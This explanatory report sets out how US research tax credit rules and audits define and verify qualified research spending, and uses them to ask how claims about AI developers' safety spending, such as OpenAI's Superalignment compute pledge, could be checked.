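# Research tax credit audits as a precedent for verifying AI safety spending

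## What is the research tax credit, and what has it to do with AI safety spending?

Companies sometimes report how much they spent on a category of work defined by its purpose, such as research or safety. Such a figure is harder to check than a wage bill. A payroll record shows that an engineer earned $15,000 in March, but not whether she spent the month testing an untried design or adapting an old one for a customer. To find that out, an outsider must rely largely on the company's records and its staff's memories.

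Tax authorities have dealt with this problem for decades, because many governments give tax relief for research. The United States does so through the research credit in Section 41 of the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax statute. A company works out how much it spent on research and claims the credit on its tax return. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may accept the figure or dispute it, and the courts decide any disputes the two sides cannot settle.

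OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made a similarly structured claim in 2023, when it promised a fifth of its computing power to the safety of future AI systems. Journalists later reported that it had delivered far less. Outsiders have had no good way to resolve the disagreement, partly because there is no accepted definition of safety spending. The history of the research credit gives some idea of how far a legal definition and a staff of examiners can settle such a question.

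### What the credit is for and what it costs

A tax credit of $1 million saves a company $1 million in tax, if it owes that much. A deduction of $1 million saves only $210,000 at the 21% US corporate rate, because it reduces the company's taxable income rather than the tax itself. Companies can deduct their research costs and also claim the credit, but Congress requires them to reduce one of the two benefits.

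The economic case for the subsidy is that a company paying for research keeps only part of the benefit. Other firms learn from the results, so the market by itself produces too little research. Estimates collected in *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) typically put the return to society at two to four times the return to the firm. Congress first enacted the credit in 1981, at a rate of 25%, and set it to expire after 1985. Congress then modified and extended the credit over three decades before making it permanent in 2015.

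The US Treasury's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027* estimates that the credit cost the government $36.5 billion in fiscal year 2026 and will cost $38.8 billion in fiscal year 2027, rising to $60 billion by 2035. These are estimates of forgone revenue. Repealing the credit would not necessarily raise the same amount, since companies would change their behaviour. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which produces estimates for Congress, puts the cost at $188.9 billion for fiscal years 2025 to 2029, close to the roughly $196 billion that the Treasury's annual figures add up to for the same period. By the committee's estimates, only one corporate tax break costs more.

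Public data on who claims the credit are much older. Companies claimed $12.6 billion in 2014, the latest year for which the Congressional Research Service had IRS figures. Manufacturers accounted for 59% of that and the information sector for 17%. In 2013, corporations with at least $250 million in revenue made 14% of the claims and received 85% of the money, so a tax examiner can cover most of the money by looking closely at a fairly small number of large companies. The researchers see no reason to think the pattern has changed, but data from 2013 and 2014 can't show where today's AI developers fall in it.

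A company that owes no income tax gets little immediate benefit from the credit. It can generally carry an unused credit back one year or forward up to 20, and some young, small companies can instead use up to $500,000 of the credit a year against payroll tax.

### How a company calculates the credit

The credit applies only to qualified research expenses (QREs), which are wages, supplies, contract research payments and computer rental for work that meets a four-part legal test. Congress wanted to pay for increases in research rather than research that companies would have done anyway, so a company first subtracts from its QREs a base amount that represents its normal research spending.

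Most of the money goes out under a method that Congress added as an option, the alternative simplified credit:

credit = 14% × (this year's QREs − half the average QREs of the previous three years)

Suppose a company has QREs of $100 million this year and averaged $80 million over the previous three. Its base amount is $40 million, and its credit is 14% of the $60 million excess, or $8.4 million. If the company had no QREs in at least one of those three years, the credit is instead 6% of all of this year's QREs, or $6 million.

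If the same company adds another $10 million of QREs, its credit rises by $1.4 million, to $9.8 million. The increase is the same whether the company hired new researchers or decided that some engineers already on the payroll had been doing research all along, so the definition matters a great deal to both sides.

The company loses part of this gain later. An extra dollar of QREs this year raises the three-year average by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years, which raises the base amount by a sixth of a dollar. The company gains 14 cents now and loses about 2.3 cents in each of those years, for a net gain of 7 cents. Discounting the later losses makes the gain slightly larger, and the Congressional Research Service puts the effective rate at about 8%. A company that permanently moved $10 million a year into the category would gain $1.4 million in the first year, then less each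 year until the fourth, when the gain would settle at $700,000 a year. The base amount therefore weakens the incentive to stretch the category but doesn't remove it.

Congress kept the older method as the regular credit, which is 20% of the QREs above a base amount. The base depends on the company's revenue and, for older firms, on the ratio of research to revenue between 1984 and 1988, but it can never be less than half of current QREs. Nearly all companies hit this floor, so their credit is 10% of their total QREs. The company with $100 million of QREs could get at most $10 million this way. In its *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025), the form for claiming the credit, the IRS suggests that companies eligible for both methods calculate the credit each way.

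It is doubtful that these rules succeed in rewarding only additional research. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the credit does no better at this than a flat percentage of all research spending would, and that a flat credit of around 8.2% would give the same incentive. The base amount still matters to anyone checking a claim, because it makes the company's entitlement under the simplified method depend on four years of research spending rather than one.

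### Who has to prove the claim

A company claiming the US research tax credit must keep records detailed enough to show that its expenses are eligible, but the regulations do not prescribe any particular kind of record, as Roberson, Donatello and colleagues (2026) explain in *Research Credit Audits*. They work at KPMG, which advises companies on these claims, and they recommend that claimants document each project while the work is going on and do the same for the base years.

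A recent case shows what the rule means when records are missing. In *George v. Commissioner* (2026), a poultry producer claimed the credit for trials meant to improve its chickens' health. The US Tax Court, which hears disputes between taxpayers and the IRS, allowed the expenses that the producer could support with documents from the time of the trials. The producer had too little evidence for the base years to support even an informed estimate, so the court cut the rate to 6%.

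That outcome would reduce the credit for the company in the worked example from $8.4 million to $6 million, even if nobody doubted any of this year's $100 million. A company that makes a public statement about its safety budget, with no tax benefit attached, doesn't risk losing money this way, because the statement stands even if the company's records are poor.

### What OpenAI promised

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work on superintelligence alignment, the problem of ensuring that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem in its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Compute means processing capacity, mainly on the specialised chips used to train and run AI models.

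Theிphrase "secured to date" fixed the total at July 2023, so the promised amount did not grow as OpenAI bought more chips. If the company later had four times as much capacity, the promised amount would be 5% of the new total. The timing was much less clear. According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it in the last year. If both percentages refer to the July 2023 capacity, the first schedule provides four times as much computing power as the second.

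OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn, a journalist at Fortune, that it had never received anything close to 20%, however the figure was interpreted. The team drew on a regular budget that the company reassessed each quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds. The sources agreed that the team had trouble getting compute but disagreed about when the trouble began. They were anonymous, which limits how much a reader can conclude from their account, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

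In April 2026, an investigation by The New Yorker found that the team had received 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. (Kahn's article gives the same percentages, but as part of a source's hypothetical schedule, not as a measurement.) The figure is second-hand, so it deserves some caution. It is also hard to interpret without knowing which total it is a share of, since OpenAI had less compute in July 2023 than it did by the following spring.

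Even if the figure is right, OpenAI did not necessarily break its promise. The four years run until July 2027, and a company that planned to deliver nearly everything in the final year could have given 1–2% in the first and still kept its word. OpenAI also didn't promise the compute to the Superalignment team alone. It called the team its main bet and said it expected many other teams to contribute. This defence is strained, given the refused requests and the team's closure after ten months, but the wording allows it, and an outsider who knows only the percentage cannot rule it out.

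OpenAI's account of the promise has also changed. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), US senators asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment of 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. OpenAI replied that it would do so over multiple years, according to the broadcaster NDTV. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company".

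That is a different promise, because both the category of work and the total used to calculate the 20% changed. In 2023 OpenAI had described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, including work on misuse, disinformation and bias. "Safety efforts across the entire company" could cover both. OpenAI could therefore move towards 20% under the later wording by counting work it was already doing in 2023, just as the company in the tax example could raise its credit by reclassifying engineers it already employed. Altman's version also dropped the reference to compute secured by July 2023, which could make the promise larger.

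### What the accounts show

The figures available so far suggest that a developer's financial accounts could not settle such questions. The research organisation Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three AI companies for which it could find enough data: Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. It separates spending on compute for research and development from spending on inference, which means running finished models for users.

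| Spending, US$ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | (under staff) | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

None of these rows is specific to safety, and safety work could fall under any of them. An alignment researcher's salary is a staff cost, her experiments use R&D compute, and a filter that screens a chatbot's answers for dangerous content uses inference compute every time someone asks a question. The figures also vary in quality. MiniMax's and Z.ai's come from documents the companies had to publish when they went public in January 2026, whereas Epoch AI pieced together Anthropic's from press reports and calls them somewhat speculative.

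Based on the table, a fifth of Anthropic's R&D compute in 2025 would be worth about $820 million, and 1–2% of it between $41 million and $82 million. Anthropic made no such pledge, but at a developer of that size the gap between the promised fifth and the reported 1–2% would exceed $700 million a year.

Some safety spending is easy to verify because it goes to another organization, and an outsider can check the payment against the recipient's books. For example, OpenAI has announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK AI Security Institute created. In the same announcement, OpenAI describes frontier developers as uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs advanced models and a lot of compute. That research takes place inside the company, so there is no recipient whose books an outsider could check.

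Tax credits may become more directly connected to AI safety spending. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. The IRS would help administer the credit. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel cites the fate of the Superalignment team as one reason developers need the incentive.

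## What makes an activity qualified research?

An engineer's wages count towards the research credit if her work passes the four-part test in Section 41(d) of the tax code, not just because she works in a research department. Congress added that test in 1986, five years after it created the credit, because companies had been applying the original definition too broadly.

### How Congress narrowed the definition

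Congress borrowed the definition for the 1981 credit from the existing tax code. Section 174 let companies deduct "research or experimental expenditures" at once instead of treating them as a long-term investment. Regulations from 1957 described these as research and development costs "in the experimental or laboratory sense". *Regulations jettison discovery test* reports that Congress adopted this definition with three exclusions and rejected narrower definitions from earlier versions of the bill. The wording had mostly affected when a company got its deduction, but it now determined whether the company received a subsidy, so companies had a much stronger reason to read it generously.

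GAO, the audit office of Congress, testified in *Use and Effectiveness of the Research and Experimentation Tax Credit* (1984) that firms in many sectors were soon claiming the credit. More than half of the money in its sample went to 53 large corporations, most of them in high technology or heavy industry.

In their reports on the 1986 tax reform (House report 99-426 and Senate report 99-313), the tax committees of both houses objected that companies had applied the definition of research too broadly, and that some had claimed the credit for virtually any expense of developing a product. Many claimants were not in high-technology industries. *Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (1998), a set of proposed IRS rules, is the source of this summary. The IRS was defending a strict reading at the time, so it had a reason to pick the sternest passages. But Congress did act on the complaint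 by writing a definition of qualified research into Section 41, and the definition's four conditions still apply.

### The four conditions

A company must meet all four conditions separately for each business component, meaning the product, process, software, technique, formula or invention it is working on. Most of the examples below involve imaginary companies that the Treasury uses to illustrate the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*.

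First, the money must count as research spending under Section 174 or, for research inside the United States in tax years beginning after 2024, under Section 174A. The U.S. Code's *Domestic research or experimental expenditures* keeps Section 174's term for this spending but excludes foreign research. The spending must relate to the company's business and aim to remove uncertainty about developing or improving a product. A company is uncertain if the information available to it doesn't establish at least one of these things: whether it can make the product, how to make it, or what the right design is. For example, a company that knows it can build a lighter bicycle frame may still be uncertain about the design.

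In an example from the Section 174 regulations, a manufacturer spends $31,000 on a custom machine, including $10,000 on a model used to settle the design and $1,000 on testing whether certain features will fit. That $11,000 qualifies as research spending, but the other $20,000 does not, because the manufacturer spends it on building the customer's machine after resolving the uncertainty. In *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner*, federal appeals judge Brennan (2023) contrasted this clear division with the vague records of a shipbuilder whose claim he rejected.

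The company must also be looking for information that is technological in nature, which means that its experiments rely on the physical or biological sciences, engineering or computer science. It can use principles that everyone in the field already knows. In one example, a carmaker lowers a car's hood to meet fuel economy rules. This changes the flow of air to the engine and the cooling system, and the engineers don't know how to design around the change. They model and test several alternatives, and this work meets the requirement. An insurance company developing a new life policy studies how the price will affect demand, how much interest rates may move and how many policyholders will die. The mathematics may well be harder than the carmaker's, but the work doesn't meet the requirement because the regulations treat it as economics and business management, which the statute excludes.

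A US patent, other than a design patent, is conclusive evidence that a company was seeking technological information to resolve an uncertainty. This is one of the few points on which a tax examiner can rely on someone else's technical judgement. The IRS's *Audit techniques guide* (2005) reminds examiners that a patent doesn't prove the rest of the test. The patent also usually arrives after the year in which the company did the research.

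Third, the company must intend to use the information in a new or improved business component of its own. Suppose a food manufacturer wants to shred one of its products more finely. Nobody sells a thin enough blade, and the material in its existing blade breaks when machined that thin, so the manufacturer tries out new designs and materials. This work passes the test even though the company will only use the blade on its own production line. A retailer that compares several vendors' warehouse software and buys the best one fails because, although it made a technical choice, it didn't develop anything. Companies often skip this step. The IRS complains in its guide that they put all their research into one broad category without identifying the component that each piece of work was for.

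In the cases discussed here, companies and the IRS argue about the fourth condition, which is that substantially all of the research must form part of a process of experimentation. The company must identify an uncertainty, identify one or more alternatives that might resolve it, and evaluate them, for instance by modelling, simulation or systematic trial and error. For example, a company that needs to spread web requests across several servers fails the condition if it chooses a simple method that sends requests to each server in turn, without testing any alternative. Another company, whose traffic is so volatile that existing methods can't cope, passes because it designs and tests several new algorithms. Because the condition requires a search for an answer, work doesn't qualify if an engineer recognises the right method immediately.

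The experiments must also serve a permitted purpose, which means improving function, performance, reliability or quality. Research into style, taste, cosmetic or seasonal design doesn't count, so a widget maker that paints samples in several shades of green and asks its customers which they prefer doesn't qualify, even though it has compared alternatives.

### The 80% fraction

"Substantially all" means at least 80%. For each business component, the company works out:

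share = research activities that are part of a process of experimentation ÷ all research activities on the component

The denominator includes only activities that meet the first condition and avoid the statutory exclusions. Routine quality control and building a machine after the engineers have settled the design are therefore left out of the fraction entirely. The numerator includes the activities in the denominator that were also part of a process of experimentation. A company can measure activities by cost or on any other reasonable basis that it applies consistently. As Brennan explained, supply costs are not part of the fraction. A company also has to measure what its staff did, and can't rely on the newness of its product instead.

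The Tax Court had left the cost of building prototypes out of the numerator but kept it in the denominator. Brennan disagreed because this would make it much harder for a company developing a car to reach 80% than for one developing a plastic fork, simply because a model car costs more to build. He held that building a prototype can count as experimentation if the company uses it to test alternatives methodically, but that building one isn't enough by itself.

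In the carmaker's case, experiments make up 85% of the work on the new model, so the whole project qualifies, including the other 15%, as long as that remainder meets the first condition and none of the exclusions applies. At 79%, the project as a whole would fail. A company and the IRS could therefore agree about what nearly every engineer did and still disagree about the entire claim. Chou (2021), an IRS lawyer, advised examiners in *Section 41 Research Credit Claims* that each component must pass on its own even when the company or the IRS works from a statistical sample.

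### Shrinking back

If a component fails the test as a whole, the company applies the shrinking-back rule. It repeats the test on the most significant part of the component, then on a smaller part, until a part passes or the most basic element fails.

Suppose a company redesigns a delivery drone and pays its engineers $10 million, all of which belongs in the denominator. It can show that $6 million of this paid for experimentation.

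| Part tested | Research wages | Of which experimentation | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole drone | $10.0 million | $6.0 million | 60% | Fails |
| Propulsion system | $6.0 million | $4.5 million | 75% | Fails |
| Battery pack (within the propulsion system) | $4.0 million | $3.6 million | 90% | Passes |

The company can count all $4 million it spent on the battery pack, including the $400,000 that didn't pay for experimentation. It can't count the $2.4 million of experiments on the rest of the drone unless it shows that some other part passes separately. If it had documented another $2 million of experimentation, the whole drone would have reached 80% and the company could have counted the full $10 million.

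The rule comes from the legislative history of the 1986 act. The regulations give the example of a motorcycle engine, which may fail as a whole even though its new carburettor passes. The rule can only help a claim, so the IRS can't use it to remove parts of a component that has already passed. Applying it requires records for each part, which the shipbuilder in *Little Sandy Coal* didn't have.

### What the statute excludes

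Section 41 excludes eight kinds of activity, even if they would otherwise pass the test. Two are certain internal-use software and research that another person or a government pays for. The table gives the other six, with examples from the regulations and the IRS's guide of work that is excluded and work that isn't.

| Excluded activity | Fails | May pass |
|---|---|---|
| Research after commercial production begins | A tyre maker manufactures and installs new cooling belts for its equipment | It designs the belts and tests alternative designs |
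| Adapting an existing component to one customer's needs | A software firm adjusts its accounting program for a client | A manufacturer experiments with changes to a robot it has bought for its own new process |
| Duplicating an existing component | A company copies two ingredients of a rival's petrol additive | It experiments to replace the third with something cheaper |
| Surveys, management studies, market research, routine data collection and routine quality control | A manufacturer reorganises its management | It develops a new production process after an efficiency survey |
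| Research outside the United States and its territories | American researchers work abroad | The same project's work inside the country |
| Social sciences, arts and humanities | A study of Van Gogh's life | A new formula for artists' paint |

In the last row, developing the paint can qualify even though the paint benefits the arts, because its developers rely on chemistry. The IRS's guide tells examiners that whether work qualifies depends on the activity itself, not its intended result, and that a company's own labels don't decide the question.

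For this purpose, commercial production begins when a component is ready for sale or use, or when it meets the company's own basic functional and economic requirements. Trial production runs and debugging count as coming after that point, so they don't qualify. The IRS's guide suggests looking for the document in which managers approved a product for release. If a company keeps changing its software after release, one release date may not be enough to decide what qualifies, because a project to develop an improved version counts as work on a new component and can qualify again. An examiner then has to separate improvements from repairs.

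Routine data collection causes similar problems. It was the main issue before Judge Greaves (2026) in *George v. Commissioner*, the poultry case, where the IRS suspected that someone had relabeled ordinary monitoring as research afterwards.

### Software for a company's own use

Software that a company develops mainly for its own administration must meet the four conditions and also a stricter test, the current version of which the Treasury set in 2016. Administration covers financial management, human resources and support services such as marketing, legal work and security.

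The stricter test, called the high threshold of innovation, has three requirements. First, if development succeeds, the software must cut costs, increase speed or bring another measurable improvement that is substantial and economically significant. Second, the company must commit substantial resources while facing substantial doubt, for technical reasons, about recovering them within a reasonable period. Third, the company must be unable to buy software that would do the job without modifications that themselves meet the first two requirements.

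The second requirement causes most of the difficulty. In one of the regulations' examples, a company wants to run calculations on its employees' idle computers. The project passes because the company doesn't know whether it can build a program that distributes jobs across thousands of machines and handles every error. In another, a manufacturer has to connect an old administrative system to a new one and doesn't know the right design for the interface. The project fails because the manufacturer knows it will find a design in reasonable time and recover its money, although uncertainty about design is enough for other kinds of component. Elsewhere in the regulations, the Treasury accepts very similar work on connecting two systems as a process of experimentation.

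The stricter test doesn't apply to software that a company sells or licenses, software that lets outsiders place orders or look up data, or software that a company writes for use in its own qualified research. A chatbot with paying subscribers would therefore be subject only to the ordinary conditions and the other exclusions.

Some software serves both a company's own administration and outsiders. Suppose a company spends $50,000 on such a system, in work that otherwise qualifies. If half the cost is for parts that only serve outsiders, the company can count that $25,000 without meeting the stricter test. If it can't separate out any such part but reasonably expects outsiders to account for at least 10% of the use, it can count a flat 25%, or $12,500. Below 10%, it can count nothing unless the software meets the stricter test. The flat rate is crude, but it avoids arguments about exactly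 how much of a shared system is administrative. The company still has to estimate outside use by an objective method, such as processing time or the amount of data transferred, and the treatment depends on what it intended when development began.

### Trying out products: Siemer Milling

Siemer Milling, an Illinois flour company, claimed research credits of $122,424 and $116,246 for the tax years ending in May 2011 and May 2012. The IRS disallowed both, and the company challenged the decision in Tax Court. In *Siemer Milling Company v. Commissioner*, Judge Buch (2019) reviewed each project and found that none met all four conditions.

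For one project, the company collected new varieties of wheat from breeders, milled them and measured the composition and yield of each sample to learn which would suit its customers. Buch held that the company was finding out what was available on the market, much like the retailer choosing warehouse software. The project also failed the business component condition, because the company wasn't a breeder and couldn't identify a product or process that it was trying to develop or improve. A miller that tested the same wheat while developing a particular new flour might have had a better case if it could show how the tests had guided the recipe.

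In projects that looked more like laboratory science, Siemer had treated flour with heat and added ozone during milling to reduce bacteria. Buch accepted that work of this kind relied on biology, but the company had only described the steps it took, without showing what hypothesis it was testing or how the results of one trial had changed the next. Siemer also said it had been unsure whether a new milling machine could run faster than 3,600 revolutions per minute. The machine's maker had already supplied data on wheat tests at up to 4,500, so Buch found no real uncertainty about the speed.

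Buch did reject two of the IRS's arguments. The first was that a company without qualified engineers or scientists could not have relied on engineering or science, and the second was that nobody could face the same uncertainty for more than one year.

For work to count as experimentation, he required a "methodical plan" with a series of trials to test a hypothesis, refine it and test it again. He took the wording from earlier Tax Court decisions. The current regulations don't mention hypotheses, and they accept systematic trial and error as a way to evaluate alternatives. In 1998 the IRS proposed a rule built around forming and refining hypotheses, but the Treasury left that language out of the final text. The courts now apply a standard close to the one it dropped, so a company that reads only the regulations could underestimate what a judge will expect.

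### The discovery standard and the value of research

The 1998 proposal would also have required a company to seek knowledge that "exceeds, expands, or refines the common knowledge of skilled professionals" in its field, which would have made the credit much narrower. Small advances could qualify, and in some circumstances a company could qualify without being the first to achieve the advance.

The IRS included this discovery standard in the final version of *Credit for Increasing Research Activities*, issued in January 2001. The Treasury and the IRS then reviewed the new regulations and asked for comments, and the IRS proposed revisions before the end of the year. After a public hearing in March 2002, the IRS dropped the standard in revised final regulations issued in January 2004. These explicitly do not require a company to seek anything beyond the common knowledge of its field. The company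 only has to resolve an uncertainty that the information available to it doesn't settle.

The change made claims easier both to make and to check. An examiner now needs to know what information one company had, rather than what skilled professionals across a whole field understood at the time, as the discovery standard required. That can still be difficult, but the company's own files may contain the answer. However, the change also weakened the link between the credit and its economic justification, since other firms learn little from a company that works out something they already know.

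A company can count a project as qualified research even if every design failed, while a company that gets a valuable product right without testing any alternatives may have no qualified research to count. If a government defined safety spending in the same way, an examiner could establish that a developer's staff had experimented on a safety problem, but that would not show that the developer's systems had become any safer.

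The four-part test also doesn't measure social value. A carmaker's attempt to save fuel and a food manufacturer's attempt to shred more finely qualify on the same terms. The Congressional Research Service (2016) reports that critics fault the credit for failing to target projects with relatively high returns to society. The complaint is sound economics, but estimating those returns would require an examiner to predict who might benefit from a new blade or engine years later. Under the four-part test, the examiner instead looks at past work, such as whether the engineers compared several designs, and their results may still be on file.

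## Which staff and which costs count?

Once a company has shown that a project is qualified research, it still has to work out how much of its spending on the project counts. The laboratory's rent and the wages of payroll staff don't qualify, even though the research couldn't go on without them. Wages are often the largest part of a claim, so companies and the IRS argue a good deal about whose work was close enough to the experiments.

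### Doing, supervising and supporting research

An employee's wages count for the time she spends doing, directly supervising or directly supporting qualified research. The IRS regulation that defines these activities, *Qualified Research Expenses*, gives a scientist conducting laboratory experiments as an example of doing research. The scientist's immediate manager counts as a direct supervisor even if he never runs an experiment, but the manager above him doesn't, even if she is a qualified research scientist.

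Direct support is harder to define. A machinist who makes a part for an experimental model provides it, and so does a clerk who compiles research data, but an accountant who tracks research costs does not. A laboratory worker who cleans the research equipment counts, but a janitor who cleans the laboratory doesn't.

An employee's job title does little to determine whether their wages qualify. The IRS lists secretaries and in-house patent lawyers among the staff whose wages usually don't qualify. But a secretary's wages can qualify for time spent typing up the results of qualifying experiments.

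### The 80% wage rule

Unless a company can show that another method is more appropriate, it divides each employee's pay according to time:

qualifying wages = total wages × (time on qualifying services ÷ total time worked)

If the result is at least 80% of her wages for the year, the company can count all of them. This rule applies to each employee and is separate from the 80% test for experimentation, which applies to each business component. Here is how it works for three employees who each earn $200,000.

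| Employee | Time on qualifying services | Wages that count |
|---|---|---|
| Research engineer | 85% | $200,000 |
| Engineering manager | 60% | $120,000 |
| Quality assurance technician | 10% | $20,000 |

The technician's $20,000 is a valid claim. The Tax Adviser's *The research credit* reports that in *Suder*, a 2014 case, the Tax Court accepted small percentages for quality assurance and shipping staff who had helped with product development.

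If the research engineer had spent 79% of her time on qualifying services, the company could have counted $158,000 of her wages. At 80%, which is only 24 minutes more in a 40-hour week, it can count all $200,000. That adds $42,000 to its QREs and $5,880 to its credit at the 14% rate. A company can also gain by reassigning the same work. Two engineers who each earn $200,000 and spend 60% of their time on research add $240,000 to the claim. If one takes over some of the other's research, so that they spend 80% and 40%, they add $280,000.

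The wage rule can add to the overcounting that the experimentation test allows. Suppose an engineer spends 80% of her time on a component, and 80% of the research on that component is experimentation. The company can count her whole salary, although experiments may have taken up only 64% of her time. Rounding up spares companies from accounting for every staff meeting, but the final figure can be well above what the company spent on experiments, even if nobody has made a mistake.

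### Technical writers

By the early 1990s, companies that made software and computer equipment were claiming the research tax credit for the wages of technical writers, who write user manuals. IRS examiners argued that none of these wages qualified. The companies replied that, besides writing manuals, the writers worked with engineers during a product's initial design, tested the product against its specifications, found flaws and proposed changes. They said the writers also advised programmers on the user interface, wrote the help screens and prepared documents for trials at customers' sites.

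The IRS's appeals office tries to settle disputes before they reach court. In *Wages of Technical Writers and the Research Credit* (1993), it told its officers to find out what the writers had actually done rather than accept either side's general answer. Officers could use evidence such as job descriptions and sworn statements from writers and engineers. The office thought writing a help screen probably wasn't experimental, because it seemed like writing a manual for display on a monitor. A trial at a customer's site didn't qualify just because the company called it beta testing. A writer with an English degree could still have supported research directly, but officers could consider the degree if the company said he had done technological research himself.

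The office advised special care with any claim that a writer had spent 80% or more of his time on qualifying services, because the company could then also count the hours he spent on manuals. If a writer earned $100,000, the company could include $30,000 in its claim by estimating 30%, or the full $100,000 by estimating 80%. Companies therefore had a reason to prefer the higher estimate. In 2005, the IRS still listed technical writers as a standard issue for examiners.

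### The president of a scoreboard company

The 1993 guidelines made one concession to senior managers, who count as first-line managers for any part of their job that involves supervising researchers directly. Gayla Moore was the sole owner of Nevco, a scoreboard maker. She and her husband, Scott, who filed their taxes jointly, claimed the credit for the 2014 and 2015 salary and bonus of the company's president, Gary Robert, and the IRS responded by seeking another $68,263 in income tax for 2014 and $141,945 for 2015, according to Freeman Law's *Moore v. Comm’r*.

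Robert was a better candidate than most executives. He was an engineer by training, left most of the administration to colleagues and worked with Nevco's engineers on new products. Grant Thornton's *Tax Court sides with IRS R&D credit claim* reports that the Moores said he spent about 50–65% of his time on product development. But the Tax Court pointed out that product development is broader than qualified research. Deciding what a new scoreboard should do, for example, is part of developing it but isn't an experiment. The Moores had no estimate of how much of Robert's development time went to qualified research.

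The court also held that Nevco's president wasn't the engineers' first-line manager and hadn't directly supported their research. The IRS had been willing to accept the wages of the company's director of engineering, but the president's didn't qualify.

The Moores appealed and lost. In FindLaw's *Scott Moore and Gayla Moore v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, Judge Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, discussed only the missing estimate. The IRS agreed that Robert had spent a lot of time on research of some kind, but nobody could say what fraction of it was experimentation, including trial and error, so nobody could calculate the credit. An AI company would face much the same difficulty if its chief executive said he spent half his time on safety. That could be true, but "safety" could include meetings with regulators, decisions about product launches and actual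 research, and a single percentage doesn't separate them.

### Supplies and ordinary production

Supplies count if staff use them to perform qualified research. General overheads don't, and electricity is usually an overhead. A company can't count the power that lights its laboratory, but it may be able to count the power a high-energy laser uses if it shows that the research required extraordinary extra power. According to the IRS's audit guide, comparing electricity use per square foot in a laboratory and an office isn't enough to show this.

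Companies can also count supplies that go into a pilot model, a version of a product that they make to resolve a technical uncertainty about it. In *George*, the poultry case, the Tax Court allowed the cost of feed for the experimental flocks because the producer had to feed the birds to develop its pilot models. The court included the full cost of the feed and let the producer claim supplies without claiming any wages, as KPMG (2026) explains.

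The rule is less clear for supplies a company would have bought anyway. Union Carbide, a chemical manufacturer, tested changes to its production processes during ordinary production runs and sold what it made. It claimed the raw materials for those runs as research supplies. The Tax Court rejected the claim in 2009, and the Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the decision in 2012. Union Carbide would have bought the materials and made the products even without the research, so the courts regarded the materials as an indirect research cost, which the regulation on supplies excludes. Only the additional cost of the experiment could count.

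Suppose a plant uses $10 million of raw materials in a production run and spends another $200,000 to test a new catalyst during it. If only the additional cost counts, the test adds $28,000 to the company's credit at the 14% rate. If the raw materials count too, it adds $1,428,000, about seven times what the company spent on the test. Any manufacturer would then have a reason to attach a small experiment to every large production run.

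The decision makes good economic sense, but it requires an examiner to work out what the company would have bought without the research. That is fairly easy for a plant with a full order book but much harder for a company that mixes research and production all the time.

### Plants and products: J.G. Boswell

J.G. Boswell, a group of companies that grows cotton, tomatoes and other crops, is fighting the IRS over this kind of mixture. It claimed the credit for field trials meant to improve the quality and yield of its crops. The IRS relied on *Union Carbide* to disallow most of the claim, arguing that the trials were about how to produce the crops, not about the products themselves.

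Both sides asked the Tax Court to decide the case without a trial. The court refused in 2022 because it needed to know which tests were meant to improve the product and which were meant to improve only the production process. It also rejected the IRS's attempt to exclude every cost a company would have had in normal production, even where the research was meant to improve the product. The court said the regulation on supplies didn't require such a broad exclusion. The case went to trial in November 2025. Roberson and colleagues describe the written arguments that both sides made afterward. The court had not ruled when they published their account in June 2026.

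The IRS argues that Boswell's products are the goods it sells, such as cotton lint and tomato paste. Boswell doesn't sell the plants, so the IRS treats research to improve them as research into a production process. It distinguishes the case from *George* because the experiments there were on the chickens themselves. It also says that much of what Boswell calls research was commercial farming. If a trial concerned only a process, the IRS would allow only the costs above those of normal production.

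Boswell replies that a business component can be something a company sells or something it uses in its business. It says its plants are products too, because it uses them to make cotton and tomato paste. It says that it kept its trials physically and operationally separate from commercial farming, and that it grew the experimental plants as pilot models. It also argues that, even for research into a process, the statute covers all the supplies used in the research, including those the company would have used in normal production. Two industry groups, the National Association of Manufacturers and the American Chemistry Council, support Boswell. They say that Congress made no exception for ordinary production costs and that the court should follow the statute's text rather than *Union Carbide*.

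Boswell has the stronger argument about the word "product". The statute covers things that a company only uses itself, such as the food manufacturer's thinner blade. But if everything a company uses to make a finished good is a product, hardly any research would be about a process alone, and *Union Carbide* would rarely apply. The IRS's position on costs is therefore easier to defend than its definition of "product".

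The same problem would arise if an AI developer tested a safety technique while training a model it would have built and sold anyway. The developer could count either the cost of the extra computing for the test or the cost of the whole training run as safety spending. With the second method, it could report a huge safety budget without doing much safety research.

### Research that another company pays for

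A company that hires an outside researcher can usually count 65% of what it pays. The two must make their agreement before the research starts, and the company must have a right to the results, though not necessarily an exclusive one. The agreement must also require the company to pay even if the research fails. If the company pays only for success, the payment doesn't count, because the law treats it as buying a result.

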